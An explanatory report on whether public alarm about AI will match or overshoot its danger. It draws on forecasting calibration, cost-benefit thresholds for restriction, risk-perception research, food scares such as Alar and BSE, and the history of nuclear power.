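# Predicting Whether Public Alarm About AI Will Match the Danger or Overshoot It

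## What it means for public alarm to be calibrated

Public alarm about a technology is the mix of belief, worry, attention and demand for action that arises when many people come to think the technology is dangerous. Governments write rules in response to it, so it matters whether the alarm is in proportion to the danger. Alarm over the chemicals that were thinning the ozone layer helped bring about the treaty that phased them out. Alarm can also block a useful technology for decades, and the rules can remain in force long after the evidence behind them has changed. Many people are now alarmed about artificial intelligence (AI), and they may turn out to have been too alarmed or not alarmed enough.

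To judge whether public alarm matches or overshoots the danger, we need to define three terms. The hazard of a technology is the harm it can do, measured by how likely each bad outcome is and how bad it would be. Perceived risk is how dangerous people say the technology is when asked. Public alarm includes perceived risk and any worry or political demands that accompany it.

The term "calibrated" comes from the study of forecasting. Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips (1976), in *Calibration of Probabilities*, call a person calibrated if, over the long run, the share of statements that prove true equals the probability the person gave them. For example, 80% of the events that a calibrated forecaster rates at 80% happen. If only 70% happen, the forecaster is overconfident. The public does not issue percentages, so this report must use the term more loosely. Alarm is calibrated when it is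 in proportion to the hazard, judged by the best evidence available at the time. Alarm or rules stronger than that evidence warrants are an overshoot, and weaker ones are an undershoot.

A society can overreact and underreact at the same time. *Aren't people always panicking and overreacting to things?*, a page on the website of a book arguing that superhuman AI would kill everyone, gives the example of countries that built huge battleships for the next war when they should have been building aircraft carriers. The page is advocacy, but whether or not the book is right, a society can feel about the right amount of alarm and direct it at the wrong thing.

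### Belief, worry and rules

People can misjudge how likely a harm is, or care about it more or less than its likelihood and severity warrant. Rules can also be too strict or too lax. Each of these errors can occur without the others.

Belief is the easiest to check, at least for familiar dangers. In *Facts vs. Fears*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980) describe studies in which college students and members of the League of Women Voters judged how often 41 causes of death occur in the United States. The participants usually knew which causes killed the most and the fewest people, but they overestimated rare causes and underestimated common ones. They thought homicide killed about as many people as stroke, when stroke killed about eleven times as many.

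Sjöberg (1998), in *Worry and Risk Perception*, found that worry correlated only weakly with perceived risk, even when the questions about both concerned the same hazard. Sjöberg (1999), in *Consequences of perceived risk*, reported a similar gap between perceived risk and the demand for action. People rated risk mostly by the probability of harm, so much so that some rated the risk of catching a cold as high as the risk of getting AIDS, but their demand for risk reduction depended mostly on how bad the consequences would be. The split was less clear in *Determinants of priority for risk reduction*, a survey of 122 members of the Society for Risk Analysis and 150 non-experts. Worry explained most of the differences in how much risk reduction people wanted, and worry itself depended heavily on how probable they thought the harm was.

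So probability probably does enter into what people want from government, though less directly than one might expect. A poll in which most people call some disaster unlikely does not show that they would oppose strict rules against it. Nor does strong demand settle what the law will be, since legislatures can ignore a frightened public or act ahead of a calm one. (Certain traits of a hazard, which psychologists group as dread risk and unknown risk, push the demand for rules up or down, and the next section deals with them.)

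### When a restriction is worth its cost

To judge whether a rule is too strict, one needs some idea of how strict it ought to be. A simple version goes as follows. Let p be the chance that a harm occurs and L the loss if it does. A rule against it costs C, which includes the benefits people go without as well as the expense of complying, and it prevents a share e of the harm. With no rule, the expected loss is p × L. With the rule, society pays C for certain and still faces an expected loss of p × (1 − e) × L. The rule is worth having when the expected harm it prevents exceeds its cost:

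p × e × L > C

Suppose the harm would cause a loss of $100 billion, and a rule that costs $2 billion would prevent half of it. The rule is worth adopting when the probability of harm, p, is above 2 / (0.5 × 100), or 4%. At 5%, it prevents an expected $2.5 billion in losses, more than it costs. At 3%, it prevents only an expected $1.5 billion, so it is an overrestriction, meaning a rule that costs society more than the harm it prevents.

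The threshold moves a good deal when the other numbers change:

| Loss (L) | Share prevented (e) | Cost (C) | Restrict when p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.5 | 2 | 4% |
| 1,000 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.4% |
| 10,000 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.04% |
| 100 | 0.1 | 2 | 20% |
| 100 | 0.5 | 6 | 12% |

The probability needed to justify a restriction falls in proportion as the possible loss grows. Two people can therefore agree that a disaster has a 1% chance of happening and still reasonably disagree about whether to restrict the technology, because they have different losses in mind. An ineffective rule is justified only if the danger is much more probable. The last row could describe a rule that stays in force three times as long as intended, adding to its cost each year without preventing more harm. This persistence of rules or attitudes after the evidence has changed is called lock-in. Anyone who expects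 it should include it in C from the start.

Weather forecasters have long used the same arithmetic for the simpler case in which protection works completely, so that e is 1 and the threshold is C/L. Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, apply it to Aesop's shepherd boy. If six villagers each lose an hour's work worth $10 when they respond to an alarm, the alarm costs them $60. A wolf that takes three sheep worth $200 each costs them $600. The boy should therefore shout whenever he thinks there is more than a 10% chance of a wolf, and if he does, up to 90% of his alarms will be false even though his judgement is perfect. The figure would be 45% if every probability from zero to certainty came up equally often. Nesse (2018), in *The smoke detector principle*, makes the same argument about the body's defences. If running from a lion uses 100 calories and failing to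 run does harm equivalent to losing 10,000, an animal should run from any noise with at least a 1% chance of being a lion. For noises at that threshold, 99 flights in 100 are false alarms, and Nesse regards them as normal.

False alarms also make people stop listening, as the villagers did in the fable. When Roulston and Smith assumed that compliance falls as false alarms rise, the best threshold for issuing a warning went up. In their simplest version it rose to about 58%, close to the 60% that Britain's Met Office was using for early warnings of severe weather. But their model gives little support to the idea that anyone worried about a rare catastrophe should keep quiet until nearly sure. Where confident forecasts are rare and the public is impatient with false alarms, raising the threshold cut expected costs by less than 5%, because forecasts were hardly ever strong enough to get people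 to act. Roulston and Smith also admit that nobody knows much about how compliance responds to false alarms.

The formula is only as reliable as its inputs, and for a new technology they may all be guesses. C is especially easy to understate, since the people who would have gained from a product that never appeared seldom know it. If L is large enough, almost any p will justify action, and the dispute has to shift to whether p is a serious estimate and whether the proposed rule would do any good. The formula is still useful for identifying what people disagree about, and for seeing how far demand for action would be misdirected if it followed severity alone, as Sjöberg's results suggest it mostly does. The public would then ask for too much protection from terrible but very improbable harms and too little from moderate and likely ones.

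### Why the outcome does not settle it

In the worked example, a 5% chance of disaster justified a restriction, but 19 times out of 20 the disaster would not have happened even without it, and critics could have pointed to the money spent. Lichtenstein and colleagues note that when someone gives a statement a probability of 0.7 and it proves false, that one result does not invalidate the estimate. If someone gives 0.7 to 10,000 independent statements and only 25 prove true, something is wrong with the estimates.

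The American swine flu programme of 1976 shows how hard this is to apply. Early that year, a new influenza virus infected perhaps 500 soldiers at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, killing one and making twelve others ill. It resembled the virus that experts blamed for the 1918 pandemic.

By early March 1976, health officials had found no sign of swine flu spreading between people anywhere beyond the initial outbreak. For *The Swine Flu Affair* (1978), Neustadt and Fineberg interviewed the experts who met on 10 March to advise the government. Most had privately put the chance of a pandemic between 2% and 20%, but they did not share these estimates at the meeting because they considered them personal judgement, not scientific fact. President Ford then announced a plan to vaccinate the whole country. According to *Swine flu of 1976* (2009), an interview with Fineberg, 40 million of about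 200 million Americans had been vaccinated by the end of the year, no pandemic came, and the credibility of public health suffered.

Whether the plan was a mistake depends on the costs and on where the probability lay in that unspoken range, not on the fact that no pandemic came. In the example above, 2% and 20% would fall on opposite sides of the 4% threshold. Even without hindsight, the meeting can be criticised for never settling whether ordering the vaccine should lead automatically to using it, or what evidence would be enough to stop. One adviser, Russell Alexander, favoured a pause for further evidence. The staff of the Center for Disease Control had already seen that they would be blamed either way, for wasting money if no pandemic came and for failing people if one did.

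People tend to judge the same decision more harshly when it turns out badly, even if they know the odds the decision-maker faced. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, gave 20 students descriptions of medical decisions, including the odds known at the time. In one case, a physician goes ahead with a heart operation that offers relief from pain and five more years of life expectancy but kills 8% of patients. On a scale from −3 (inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct), the students rated the decision 0.85 on average when the patient lived and −0.05 when he died. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023), a preregistered replication with 692 participants, found the same effect. People who know an outcome also tend to overestimate how predictable it was. This error, called hindsight bias, can make them judge the decision even more harshly.

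Outcomes can still be useful evidence. Baron and Hershey acknowledge that a bad result is a fair clue to the quality of a decision when nobody knows what the decision-maker knew, and that people can learn the true odds from the results of a series of similar decisions. That is a reason to look at many past alarms together, as a later section does, and to be wary of drawing a lesson from any one of them.

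### Warnings that people heed

A warning that works is also hard to judge afterward. If people act on it and prevent the harm, the outcome looks much like that of a false alarm.

Sometimes scientists can model what would have happened if a warning had been ignored. Newman, Oman and colleagues (2009), in *What would have happened to the ozone layer*, simulated a world in which nobody had regulated ozone-depleting chemicals and production had kept growing by 3% a year. That world had lost 17% of its ozone by 2020, compared with 1980, and 67% by 2065. This is strong evidence that the warning was sound, but it depends on a well-understood mechanism that researchers had checked in the laboratory and in the atmosphere, and few alarms have such a mechanism behind them.

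The Y2K bug is a less clear case. Many older programs stored the year as two digits, and people feared that computers would read 2000 as 1900 and fail all at once. The world spent as much as $500 billion on checking and repair, and on 1 January 2000 very little broke. Quiggin (2005), in *The Y2K scare*, observed that supporters of the repairs could always credit them for the lack of trouble, and so looked at those who had done little. Italy, whose official body for the problem first met in February 1999, had hardly any trouble, and neither did the many small businesses and schools that had made few preparations. American officials suggested that less advanced countries were less exposed, but Quiggin found this absurd for Italy, since the oldest systems were supposed to be the most vulnerable.

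Quiggin also argued that the evidence was available before 2000. The consultants Gartner had expected 35% of failures to occur during 1999, as organisations began to process dates in the following year, which implied about twice as many in 2000. No critical system failed in 1999, so Quiggin's best estimate for 2000 was also none. That conclusion is slightly too strong, because repairs already under way may have helped prevent failures in 1999, though some of the organisations that avoided them were poorly prepared. It is still the right kind of argument, and Quiggin had published the sceptical case in 1999, before anyone knew the result.

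People still disagree about whether the response to Y2K was excessive. In a comment on Quiggin's later retrospective, *Y2K*, a software engineer who had worked on laboratory systems said the checks had found faults that would have affected a pathology service with millions of patients. Quiggin accepts that the repairs were worthwhile for critical systems but objects to the checking of everything else, including microwave ovens. On his account, the hazard was real but the response overshot it. Quiggin writes that hardly anyone has changed their mind in twenty-five years and that almost nobody has done a serious evaluation.

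AI is harder to judge than any of these. Some of its harms, such as fraud, happen often enough to count. The largest dangers that people claim for it, such as humans losing control of systems more capable than themselves, have no track record. Slovic and colleagues point out that when a hazard is too new to judge from experience, experts have to reason from theory, and someone must judge which paths to disaster to include. Experts don't reliably notice what has been left out. When the same researchers showed professional mechanics a diagram of reasons a car might not start, with whole branches missing, the mechanics were almost as insensitive to the gaps as lay people. If governments restricted AI heavily and no catastrophe followed, it would also be hard to tell whether the restrictions had prevented one. A comparison like the one with Italy would need a country that had gone without the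 restrictions, and a danger that would have stayed inside its borders.

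## Why some dangers alarm people more than others

Tobacco kills about 400,000 Americans a year, according to figures in Kuran and Sunstein's *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999). American nuclear power stations have killed very few people. Yet when Fox-Glassman and Weber asked Americans to score the risk of dying from 30 activities and technologies in *What makes risk acceptable?* (2016), nuclear power scored 64 and smoking 56.

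For half a century, psychologists have studied what people consider, besides the number of deaths, when they call something risky. Their main tool is the psychometric paradigm, a survey method in which people rate many hazards on many traits.

### From ratings to dread

Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues set the pattern for later studies in 1978 with *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* They gave 76 people from the League of Women Voters in Oregon a list of 30 items, from swimming and food colouring to handguns and nuclear power. Some participants ranked the items by risk and others by benefit. They gave the lowest item a score of 10 and scored the rest in proportion, so 20 meant twice the risk or benefit. Everyone then said how much safer each item would have to be for its risk to be acceptable, and rated every item from 1 to 7 on nine traits, such as whether people take on the risk voluntarily.

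Fox-Glassman and Weber put the same questions to 75 Americans online in 2013. These are some of the average ratings:

| Trait (what a 7 means) | Nuclear power | X-rays | Smoking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Involuntary | 5.1 | 3.9 | 1.7 |
| Controllable by the person exposed | 2.2 | 3.5 | 5.0 |
| Kills many people at once | 6.0 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| Dreaded | 5.3 | 2.5 | 2.7 |
| Certain to be fatal when it goes wrong | 5.7 | 3.2 | 5.1 |
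| Effects delayed | 4.4 | 5.7 | 5.5 |

Many of the traits are correlated. Across the 30 items, for instance, the risks that people take on least willingly were mostly the ones they felt least able to control (a correlation of −0.80 between the first two rows). Factor analysis, a statistical method for finding such clusters, replaces the nine ratings with a few weighted sums. The first sum captures as much of the variation between hazards as possible, and the second captures as much as possible of what remains while staying uncorrelated with the first. In 2013, two sums captured 84% of the variation, and a third would have added only 6%. Each hazard can therefore be plotted as a point on a map with two axes.

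*Perception of risk* (Slovic, 1987) presented the best-known map of perceived risk, based on ratings of 81 hazards on 18 traits. One axis is dread risk. Hazards score high on it if people see them as uncontrollable, catastrophic, fatal and unfair to those who bear the danger. The other axis is unknown risk, which is high for hazards that are new, unobservable, slow to take effect and poorly understood. Dread mattered much more to laypeople. The higher a hazard scored on it, the riskier they thought it was and the more they wanted it strictly regulated. Experts' ratings had little to do with either axis and mostly followed expected annual deaths. In a ranking of the original 30 hazards by risk, members of the League of Women Voters put nuclear power first and X-rays 22nd, while experts put nuclear power 20th and X-rays 7th.

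When Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein asked League members how many people nuclear power would kill in an average year, the members gave a lower figure than for anything else on the list. They expected few deaths in most years but feared the exceptional one, so they disagreed with the experts more about a rare catastrophe than about ordinary years. The study also included only 15 experts, which is another reason not to conclude that the experts were right and the public wrong. Sjöberg argues in *Myths of the Psychometric Paradigm and how they can misinform risk communication* that experts see most risks much as the public does, but judge the risks they are responsible for managing to be drastically smaller.

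### How alarm spreads

A dreaded hazard can go unnoticed for years until an event draws attention to it. The public's alarm may depend little on how many people the event kills. A train wreck can kill many people and cause little disturbance beyond their families and friends, because the public understands trains. A small accident in a nuclear reactor or a genetics laboratory can alarm a whole country if people take it as a sign that nobody has the technology under control. Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988), in *The Social Amplification of Risk*, call what an event suggests about a danger its signal value. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant had high signal value, though it probably killed no one.

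Kasperson and colleagues divide what happens next into two stages. In the first, information about the danger passes through scientists, agencies, journalists, activists and friends, each of whom leaves out some of it and stresses the rest. Alarm tends to grow when coverage increases, experts disagree in public, or reporters dramatise the story. Reassurance may not undo the alarm, and the physicist Alvin Weinberg remarked that it is much harder to "unscare" people than to scare them.

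In the second stage, people interpret the news using rules of thumb, their values and the views of their social group, and they may respond by shunning a product or demanding new rules. These responses have their own effects, which can spread well beyond the original danger. When Switzerland recalled and burned 200 tons of Vacherin Mont d'Or cheese because of bacterial contamination, rival French producers were pleased at first, but worldwide consumption of the cheese then fell by more than 25%, regardless of who made it.

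The same process can reduce alarm. Kasperson and colleagues cite indoor radon, smoking and driving without a seat belt as serious risks in which the public took little interest. The filtering can start with the risk assessment. In 1984 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) was under pressure over chemicals in food and groundwater, so it focused on those two sources of exposure to the fumigant ethylene dibromide. Its staff knew that leaded petrol was another significant source, but the public heard only about tainted food and water, not about exposure through the air.

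The theory of social amplification describes past episodes better than it predicts new ones, because the same stages can raise or lower alarm. Its proposers called it a fledgling framework and left open whether it would ever predict how the public would respond to a new risk.

Kuran and Sunstein propose a more specific mechanism, which they call an availability cascade. People judge how likely something is partly by how easily examples come to mind, a shortcut called the availability heuristic. Suppose a few people say that a chemical is dangerous. Others who know nothing about it may reasonably believe them, assuming they know something (an informational cascade). Some people have doubts but go along or keep quiet to avoid disapproval (a reputational cascade). Both make talk of the danger more common, so examples come to mind more easily and the danger seems more plausible to the next listener.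 Activists, companies and officials can set off an availability cascade deliberately.

Kuran and Sunstein give the example of TWA Flight 800, which crashed near New York in 1996, killing all 230 people on board. None of the evidence pointed to a bomb or a missile, and officials apparently did not believe either was responsible, but saying so seemed callous. Within 45 days of its creation, a White House commission had proposed extensive new measures against terrorism, which would cost taxpayers an estimated $400 million a year. Kuran and Sunstein suspect that the measures caused deaths by persuading some travellers to drive instead, which is far more dangerous than flying. Investigators eventually concluded that fuel vapour had exploded in one of the aircraft's tanks.

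Cascades can also serve good causes, because they work the same way whether or not the people who start them are right. Kuran and Sunstein include the struggle for black civil rights among their examples, and they say such campaigns alerted the public to long-neglected problems.

*Probability Neglect* (Sunstein, 2002) also argues that when an outcome stirs intense emotion, people think about how bad it would be and too little about how likely it is, and ask the government for protection on that basis. *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks* (Sunstein and Zeckhauser, 2011) describes two experiments that fit this account. In one, people who read a vivid description of the cancer that arsenic in drinking water can cause would pay the same amount to eliminate the risk even when it was ten times as large. In the other, people wanted the same payment to accept a 1% chance of a painful but harmless electric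 shock as to accept a certain one.

According to Sunstein, large differences in probability still affect people, though less than standard theory predicts. Neglecting probability can also lead people to treat a real risk as zero. Sunstein makes an exception for dangers to which nobody can assign a probability, where it may be sensible to concentrate on the worst case. That could apply to many new technologies.

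### Stigma and two food scares

Some alarms fade when news coverage ends, but others leave a technology, product or place with a lasting reputation for danger, and people keep avoiding it. In *Coping with Stigma*, Kunreuther and Slovic (1999) call this stigma. It can be useful. A restaurant with lax hygiene deserves to lose customers, and the prospect of losing them may keep other restaurants careful. But avoidance can also do far more damage than the original danger.

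The trigger is usually an event such as an accident, an act of sabotage or the discovery of pollution, and it need not be large. In 1982, seven people died after someone put poison in capsules of the painkiller Tylenol. *Stigma Happens* (Slovic, Flynn and Gregory, 1994) reports that the print media alone ran more than 125,000 stories and that the manufacturer, Johnson & Johnson, lost more than $1 billion. After radioactive caesium contaminated children in the Brazilian city of Goiânia, hotels elsewhere in Brazil turned away the city's residents, and airline pilots refused to fly with them on board.

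The way regulators describe a risk can add to public alarm. They often express a chemical's danger as a probability of cancer, extrapolated from animals given very high doses. They could instead say how far people's exposure falls below a dose that had no harmful effect in the tests. Both statements can rest on the same results, but Kunreuther and Slovic report that people perceive more risk when given the probability.

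In 1989 such an estimate set off a scare over apples. Growers used a chemical called Alar to keep apples on the tree longer. Its manufacturer, Uniroyal, was halfway through a safety study. Moderate doses of Alar had caused no extra tumours in rats and mice, but high doses of UDMH, a carcinogen that makes up about 1% of Alar, had caused them in rodents. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, calculated from these early results that one in every 4,200 preschool children exposed would develop cancer. The television programme *60 Minutes* broadcast the claim in front of a picture of an apple with a skull and crossbones on it. The Council had planned its campaign so that shoppers would hear the message repeatedly from different outlets. Schools stopped serving apples, and one caller asked whether it would be safer to take apple juice to a toxic waste dump than to pour it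 down the kitchen drain.

The EPA put the risk at one in 111,000, and later at one in 250,000, about a sixtieth of the Council's figure. A United Nations panel concluded that Alar was not dangerous to people, although at least two scientists, David Rall and Philip Landrigan, still defended the original warning in 1998. According to Kuran and Sunstein, the EPA's first correction came too late, after demand for apples had collapsed. No official wanted to tell worried parents to wait for more research. Slovic and colleagues report that wholesale apple prices fell by about a third and that growers lost over $100 million, roughly 10% of a year's revenue. It made little sense to stop eating apples, though giving up Alar may still have been reasonable because growers soon found substitutes.

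The British beef scare began in a similar way. Bovine spongiform encephalopathy, or mad cow disease, is a fatal brain disease that spread through British cattle in the 1980s. After press reports in the autumn of 1995 that people might catch it from beef, 1.4 million households stopped buying beef, and consumption had fallen by 20% by Christmas. A dozen young people died of a similar disease, and the authorities destroyed hundreds of thousands of cattle. In 1999, Kunreuther and Slovic wrote that it was not yet clear whether this response was a public health miracle or wildly exaggerated.

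Later evidence confirmed that the danger was real. Laboratory studies matched the agent in the patients to the one in cattle, and scientists now accept that people caught variant Creutzfeldt–Jakob disease mainly by eating contaminated beef products. It has killed 178 people in Britain, far fewer than the worst forecasts, some of which exceeded 100,000. Deaths peaked at 28 a year in 2000 and then declined. The epidemic may not be quite over, because tests on stored appendixes suggest that about one Briton in 2,000 carries the abnormal protein.

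The public was right to be alarmed about BSE, but much of the alarm came late. In 1988 Britain banned the cattle feed that spread the disease, and in 1989 it banned the riskiest offal from human food. Enforcement was poor, but much of the human exposure had probably happened before shoppers became alarmed. Ministers had kept telling people that beef was safe, and in 1990 the agriculture minister offered his young daughter a beefburger on camera. An official inquiry concluded in 2000 that the government had not lied, but that its campaign of reassurance had left the public feeling betrayed. For a household in 1995, switching to chicken cost so little that even a small chance of a fatal disease could justify it.

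The two scares would have looked much alike in a survey of traits, since both involved an invisible contaminant in an everyday food, a delayed and fatal disease, and young victims. The theory predicts strong alarm about such a danger, but it doesn't show whether the alarm is justified. Finding that out took toxicology in one case and years of research on the disease in the other.

The theory is also vague about how long a stigma lasts, a question Kasperson and colleagues listed for research in 1988. In the cases where stigma faded, someone had removed the cause and customers could tell. Apples recovered after growers stopped using Alar, although Alar itself never returned to American orchards. Tylenol regained most of its market share within about a year of returning to shops in tamper-resistant packaging. People saw spray cans as a much less unknown risk in 2013 than in 1978, after manufacturers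 had replaced the propellants that damaged the ozone layer.

British beef was harder to prove safe, because the disease takes years to appear and farmers had no practical test for infection in live animals. The European Union did not fully lift its export ban until 2006, and the United States kept British beef out until 2020.

Doubt can have the same effect on land. Kunreuther and Slovic describe plots in American cities that may or may not be contaminated. Some have no market value, even though they would be worth more than the expected cost of cleanup, because each buyer fears getting a plot with an enormous bill. Inspections, clear cleanup standards and insurance would help. Reassurance works only if people trust whoever gives it, and Kunreuther and Slovic are pessimistic about that because trust takes a long time to build, one mishap can destroy it, and sometimes it never returns.

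### How well the theory predicts

Most psychometric studies average everyone's ratings before looking for patterns, which makes the theory look stronger than it is. Suppose the traits of the hazards explain 20% of the variation in individual people's ratings, and the other 80% comes from personal differences that are independent of one another. If a researcher averages the ratings of 75 people, the personal differences largely cancel out, and the traits explain about 95% of the variation in the averages, even though they still predict little about any one person's ratings.

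Sjöberg argues that the model leaves most of the variation in perceived risk and policy attitudes unexplained, that novelty matters little, and that researchers have measured dread badly. On this view, the many successful replications prove little because nearly all of them repeated the same faulty method of averaging responses across people. Bronfman, Cifuentes and colleagues (2007), in *Accounting for Variation in the Explanatory Power of the Psychometric Paradigm*, agree that averaging inflates the results. But most studies that stopped averaging, they point out, also changed the question from why some hazards worry people more to why some people worry more, so it is unclear which change made the theory look weaker. Averages may be good enough for predicting how a whole country will feel about a technology, but they are less useful for predicting politics, where a determined minority can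 matter more than the average voter.

The replications are encouraging about perceived risk and less so about the demand for rules. Fox-Glassman and Weber found nearly the same order of risks in 2013 as in 1978, with a rank correlation of 0.83, and two similar factors. Their equation for the average risk score of an item was:

perceived risk = 35.3 + 4.4 × dread − 4.5 × unknown

A model using ratings of dread and unfamiliarity explained 60% of the differences in perceived risk between items. It predicts that an item three points higher on dread would score about 13 points higher on risk. Surprisingly, people rated less familiar dangers as less risky, which counts against the idea that novelty is frightening in itself. Nuclear power had become much more familiar since 1978, falling to 10th of the 30 items on unknown risk, but people still rated its potential for catastrophe 6 out of 7.

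In 1978, people wanted the biggest reductions in the risks they rated highest, with correlations of 0.66 and 0.75 in the two groups of participants. By 2013, the correlations had dropped to 0.19 and 0.25, too low to be statistically significant in a study of that size, so a high risk rating no longer reliably came with a demand for more safety. Handguns had the highest risk score, 77, yet on average people considered the current level of risk from handguns about acceptable. Participants disagreed widely on this question, so the average may combine one camp that wanted much stricter control with another that wanted none.

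In the latest replication, Sokolowska and Rey (2025), in *The taxonomy of risky activities and technologies*, had 382 people rate 24 activities and technologies, including newer concerns such as global warming and fake news. The two factors appeared again in the averages but had only modest support in the ratings of individuals. A different pattern was very strong among individuals: the more benefit people saw in something, the less risk they saw in it. If that holds over time, people may become less afraid of a technology as they find uses for it, even if the hazard has not changed. (Researchers have also begun to run psychometric surveys on AI.)

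Alarm also varies between groups of people. *Gender, Race, and Perception of Risks*, a national survey of 1,275 white and 217 nonwhite people, found that white men rated environmental health risks as much smaller and more acceptable than everyone else did. White women, nonwhite women and nonwhite men gave more similar ratings. Differences in power, status and trust may explain this. The law professor Dan Kahan and colleagues trace it to values. In their theory of cultural cognition, people tend to accept or dismiss evidence of a danger depending on what it would mean for the way of life their group favours. They found that the low ratings came mainly from white men who believed in hierarchy and individual freedom. In an experiment on nanotechnology, they also found that giving people balanced information drove those with opposing values further apart. If views about a danger become tied to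 political identity, more information may not produce more agreement, and hardly anyone's view will be close to the average.

Finally, people do not always act on what they say in surveys. In the early 1990s the US government planned to bury nuclear waste at Yucca Mountain in Nevada, and research for the state suggested that the stigma of the site could hurt Las Vegas's economy. A critic named Metz objected that people who say they want to live far from nuclear sites often live near them, and that Las Vegas was still growing. Slovic and colleagues replied that people cannot always live where they would like, that the repository did not yet exist, and that the city might have grown even faster without the plan. They also acknowledged that people cannot know much about how they will behave in the distant future, and said that their research had never produced specific forecasts of losses. Each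 point is reasonable, but together they make the stigma theory very hard to disprove. The government never opened the repository, so the prediction remains untested.

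## Nuclear power

Nuclear power is the usual example of a technology that people fear more than its record warrants. People who make this case compare deaths per unit of electricity. Anil Markandya and Paul Wilkinson, writing in *The Lancet* in 2007, estimated that European coal plants killed about 25 people for every terawatt-hour they produced, roughly what 150,000 people use in a year. Gas plants killed about 3 and nuclear plants fewer than 0.1. Most of the deaths from coal and gas came from air pollution.

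The ranking holds even under pessimistic assumptions about the death toll from the 1986 Chernobyl accident. Some critics of the industry expect Chernobyl to cause as many as 60,000 deaths from cancer. The world's reactors have generated roughly 100,000 terawatt-hours, so 60,000 deaths would add 0.6 deaths per terawatt-hour, about a fifth of the rate for gas. But an average over the past can't rule out a rare accident much worse than any so far, which is what people have in mind when they call nuclear power dangerous.

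### From the bomb to the power station

Fear of atomic energy is older than the technology. In 1901 Ernest Rutherford and Frederick Soddy discovered that radioactive atoms change from one element into another. Soddy was soon telling the public that whoever released the energy inside atoms could destroy the earth or turn it into a Garden of Eden. *Images of nuclear energy* (Weart, 1991) traces both ideas to alchemy. The hopeful idea was popular at first, and by 1930 about 100 patent medicines containing radium were on sale for complaints from warts to baldness.

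Hiroshima made people more afraid of nuclear energy, and fallout made that fear part of daily life. In 1954 dust from an American hydrogen bomb test killed a Japanese fisherman, and within a few years some mothers were afraid to give their children fresh milk. Most protesters agreed that fallout was far from a leading cause of death. Weart thinks they were really protesting against nuclear war. The protests faded when testing moved underground, but people still saw radiation as a uniquely evil kind of pollution, and by about 1970 they had extended this view to power stations. The secretive US Atomic Energy Commission made things worse by treating the public with indifference.

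Even before any serious accident had happened at an American nuclear power station, people expected one to be an immense disaster. *Perceived Risk, Trust, and the Politics of Nuclear Waste* (Slovic, Flynn and Layman, 1991) reports that their descriptions of a typical reactor accident resembled the aftermath of a nuclear war. Such imagery can't fully explain the fear of radiation. X-rays are radiation too, but Americans dread them slightly less than smoking, perhaps because a doctor offers them and the patient understands their purpose.

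Organised opposition to nuclear power began before the accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Chernobyl in 1986. In 1975 protesters occupied the site of a planned reactor at Wyhl in West Germany, and the utility never built the reactor. Two years later police arrested more than 1,400 protesters at the site of the Seabrook nuclear plant in New Hampshire. In 1978 Austrians voted, by 50.5% to 49.5%, not to switch on a plant they had already finished. Most Americans with an opinion still favoured building more reactors at the time.

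### Three accidents

On 28 March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost its cooling water and partly melted. Little radiation escaped, but well over 100,000 people fled. Support for new plants fell, and by the early 1980s most Americans opposed them. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stopped issuing operating licences for about a year, demanded far more paperwork from builders, and stationed its own inspectors at the sites. About a third of the eventual American fleet was under construction at the time, according to the Breakthrough Institute's *Nuclear Costs Reconsidered*, and costs and delays grew most at those plants. No new construction began in the United States for three decades.

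Chernobyl was much worse. The reactor, in Soviet Ukraine, lacked the kind of containment building that surrounds Western reactors. The explosion and acute radiation sickness killed about 30 workers and firefighters within months. Thousands of people exposed as children later developed thyroid cancer, and a United Nations group estimated in 2005 that up to 4,000 of the most exposed people would eventually die from the radiation. Italians voted against nuclear power in 1987 and had closed all their reactors by 1990. Fallout had also landed on much of Germany, where a coalition that included the Green Party took office in 1998 and negotiated a plan to end nuclear power by about 2022.

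In March 2011, a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan and three reactors melted down. The tsunami killed nearly 20,000 people, while radiation from the plant killed few or none. Angela Merkel's government had just extended the lives of Germany's newer reactors, but an estimated 250,000 Germans demonstrated in the days and weeks after the accident. The government took eight of the country's seventeen reactors offline almost at once, and by May it had returned to the 2022 deadline for closing the rest. Japan had shut down all its reactors by May 2012. Britain kept its plans for new reactors, and China resumed building after a pause. These countries probably responded differently to the same accident because of conditions that predated it. Germany, for example, had a four-decade-old anti-nuclear movement and a party founded partly on its cause.

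### How alarm became lasting restriction

Rules on radiation start from the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that the risk of cancer is proportional to the dose, however small. A common estimate is a 5% chance of fatal cancer per sievert, the unit of radiation dose. Suppose a million people each receive an extra thousandth of a sievert, less than half of what nature gives them in a year. The model predicts:

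1,000,000 × 0.001 × 5% = 50 deaths

Nobody could detect those 50 deaths among the roughly 200,000 that cancer would cause in such a population anyway. The evidence is hard to interpret below about a tenth of a sievert. Critics of the model think that cells can repair small amounts of damage, but the INWORKS study of some 310,000 nuclear workers, published in 2023, found that cancer deaths rose with dose even at low levels. The model may well be roughly right, but it encourages people to think of every exposure as deadly.

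Regulators assume that no dose of radiation is safe, so they require operators to keep exposure "as low as reasonably achievable", even when it is already under the legal limit. Critics call this a ratchet, because whenever reactors become cheaper to run, their owners can afford more protection and a regulator can call it reasonable. In principle the rule has a stopping point. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission told designers to add equipment if it reduced the surrounding population's total dose at a cost of under $1,000 per rem (a hundredth of a sievert). If the risk of death is 5% per sievert, that is $2 million per death prevented, which was high for the time but not absurd. It is less clear whether inspectors and plant managers stop at any such figure in practice.

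The licensing system gave opponents more ways to delay or stop a reactor. An American utility needed one permit to build a reactor and a separate licence to run it, so hearings could hold up a finished plant while its owner paid interest on the debt. At Shoreham on Long Island, Suffolk County decided in 1983 that it could not evacuate its residents safely and refused to take part in emergency planning, which the rules had required since Three Mile Island. The utility finished the plant for around $6 billion, then agreed to sell it to the state for one dollar without ever running it commercially. A 1976 California law banned new reactors until the federal government found a way to dispose of their waste, and the ban was still in force in 2025.

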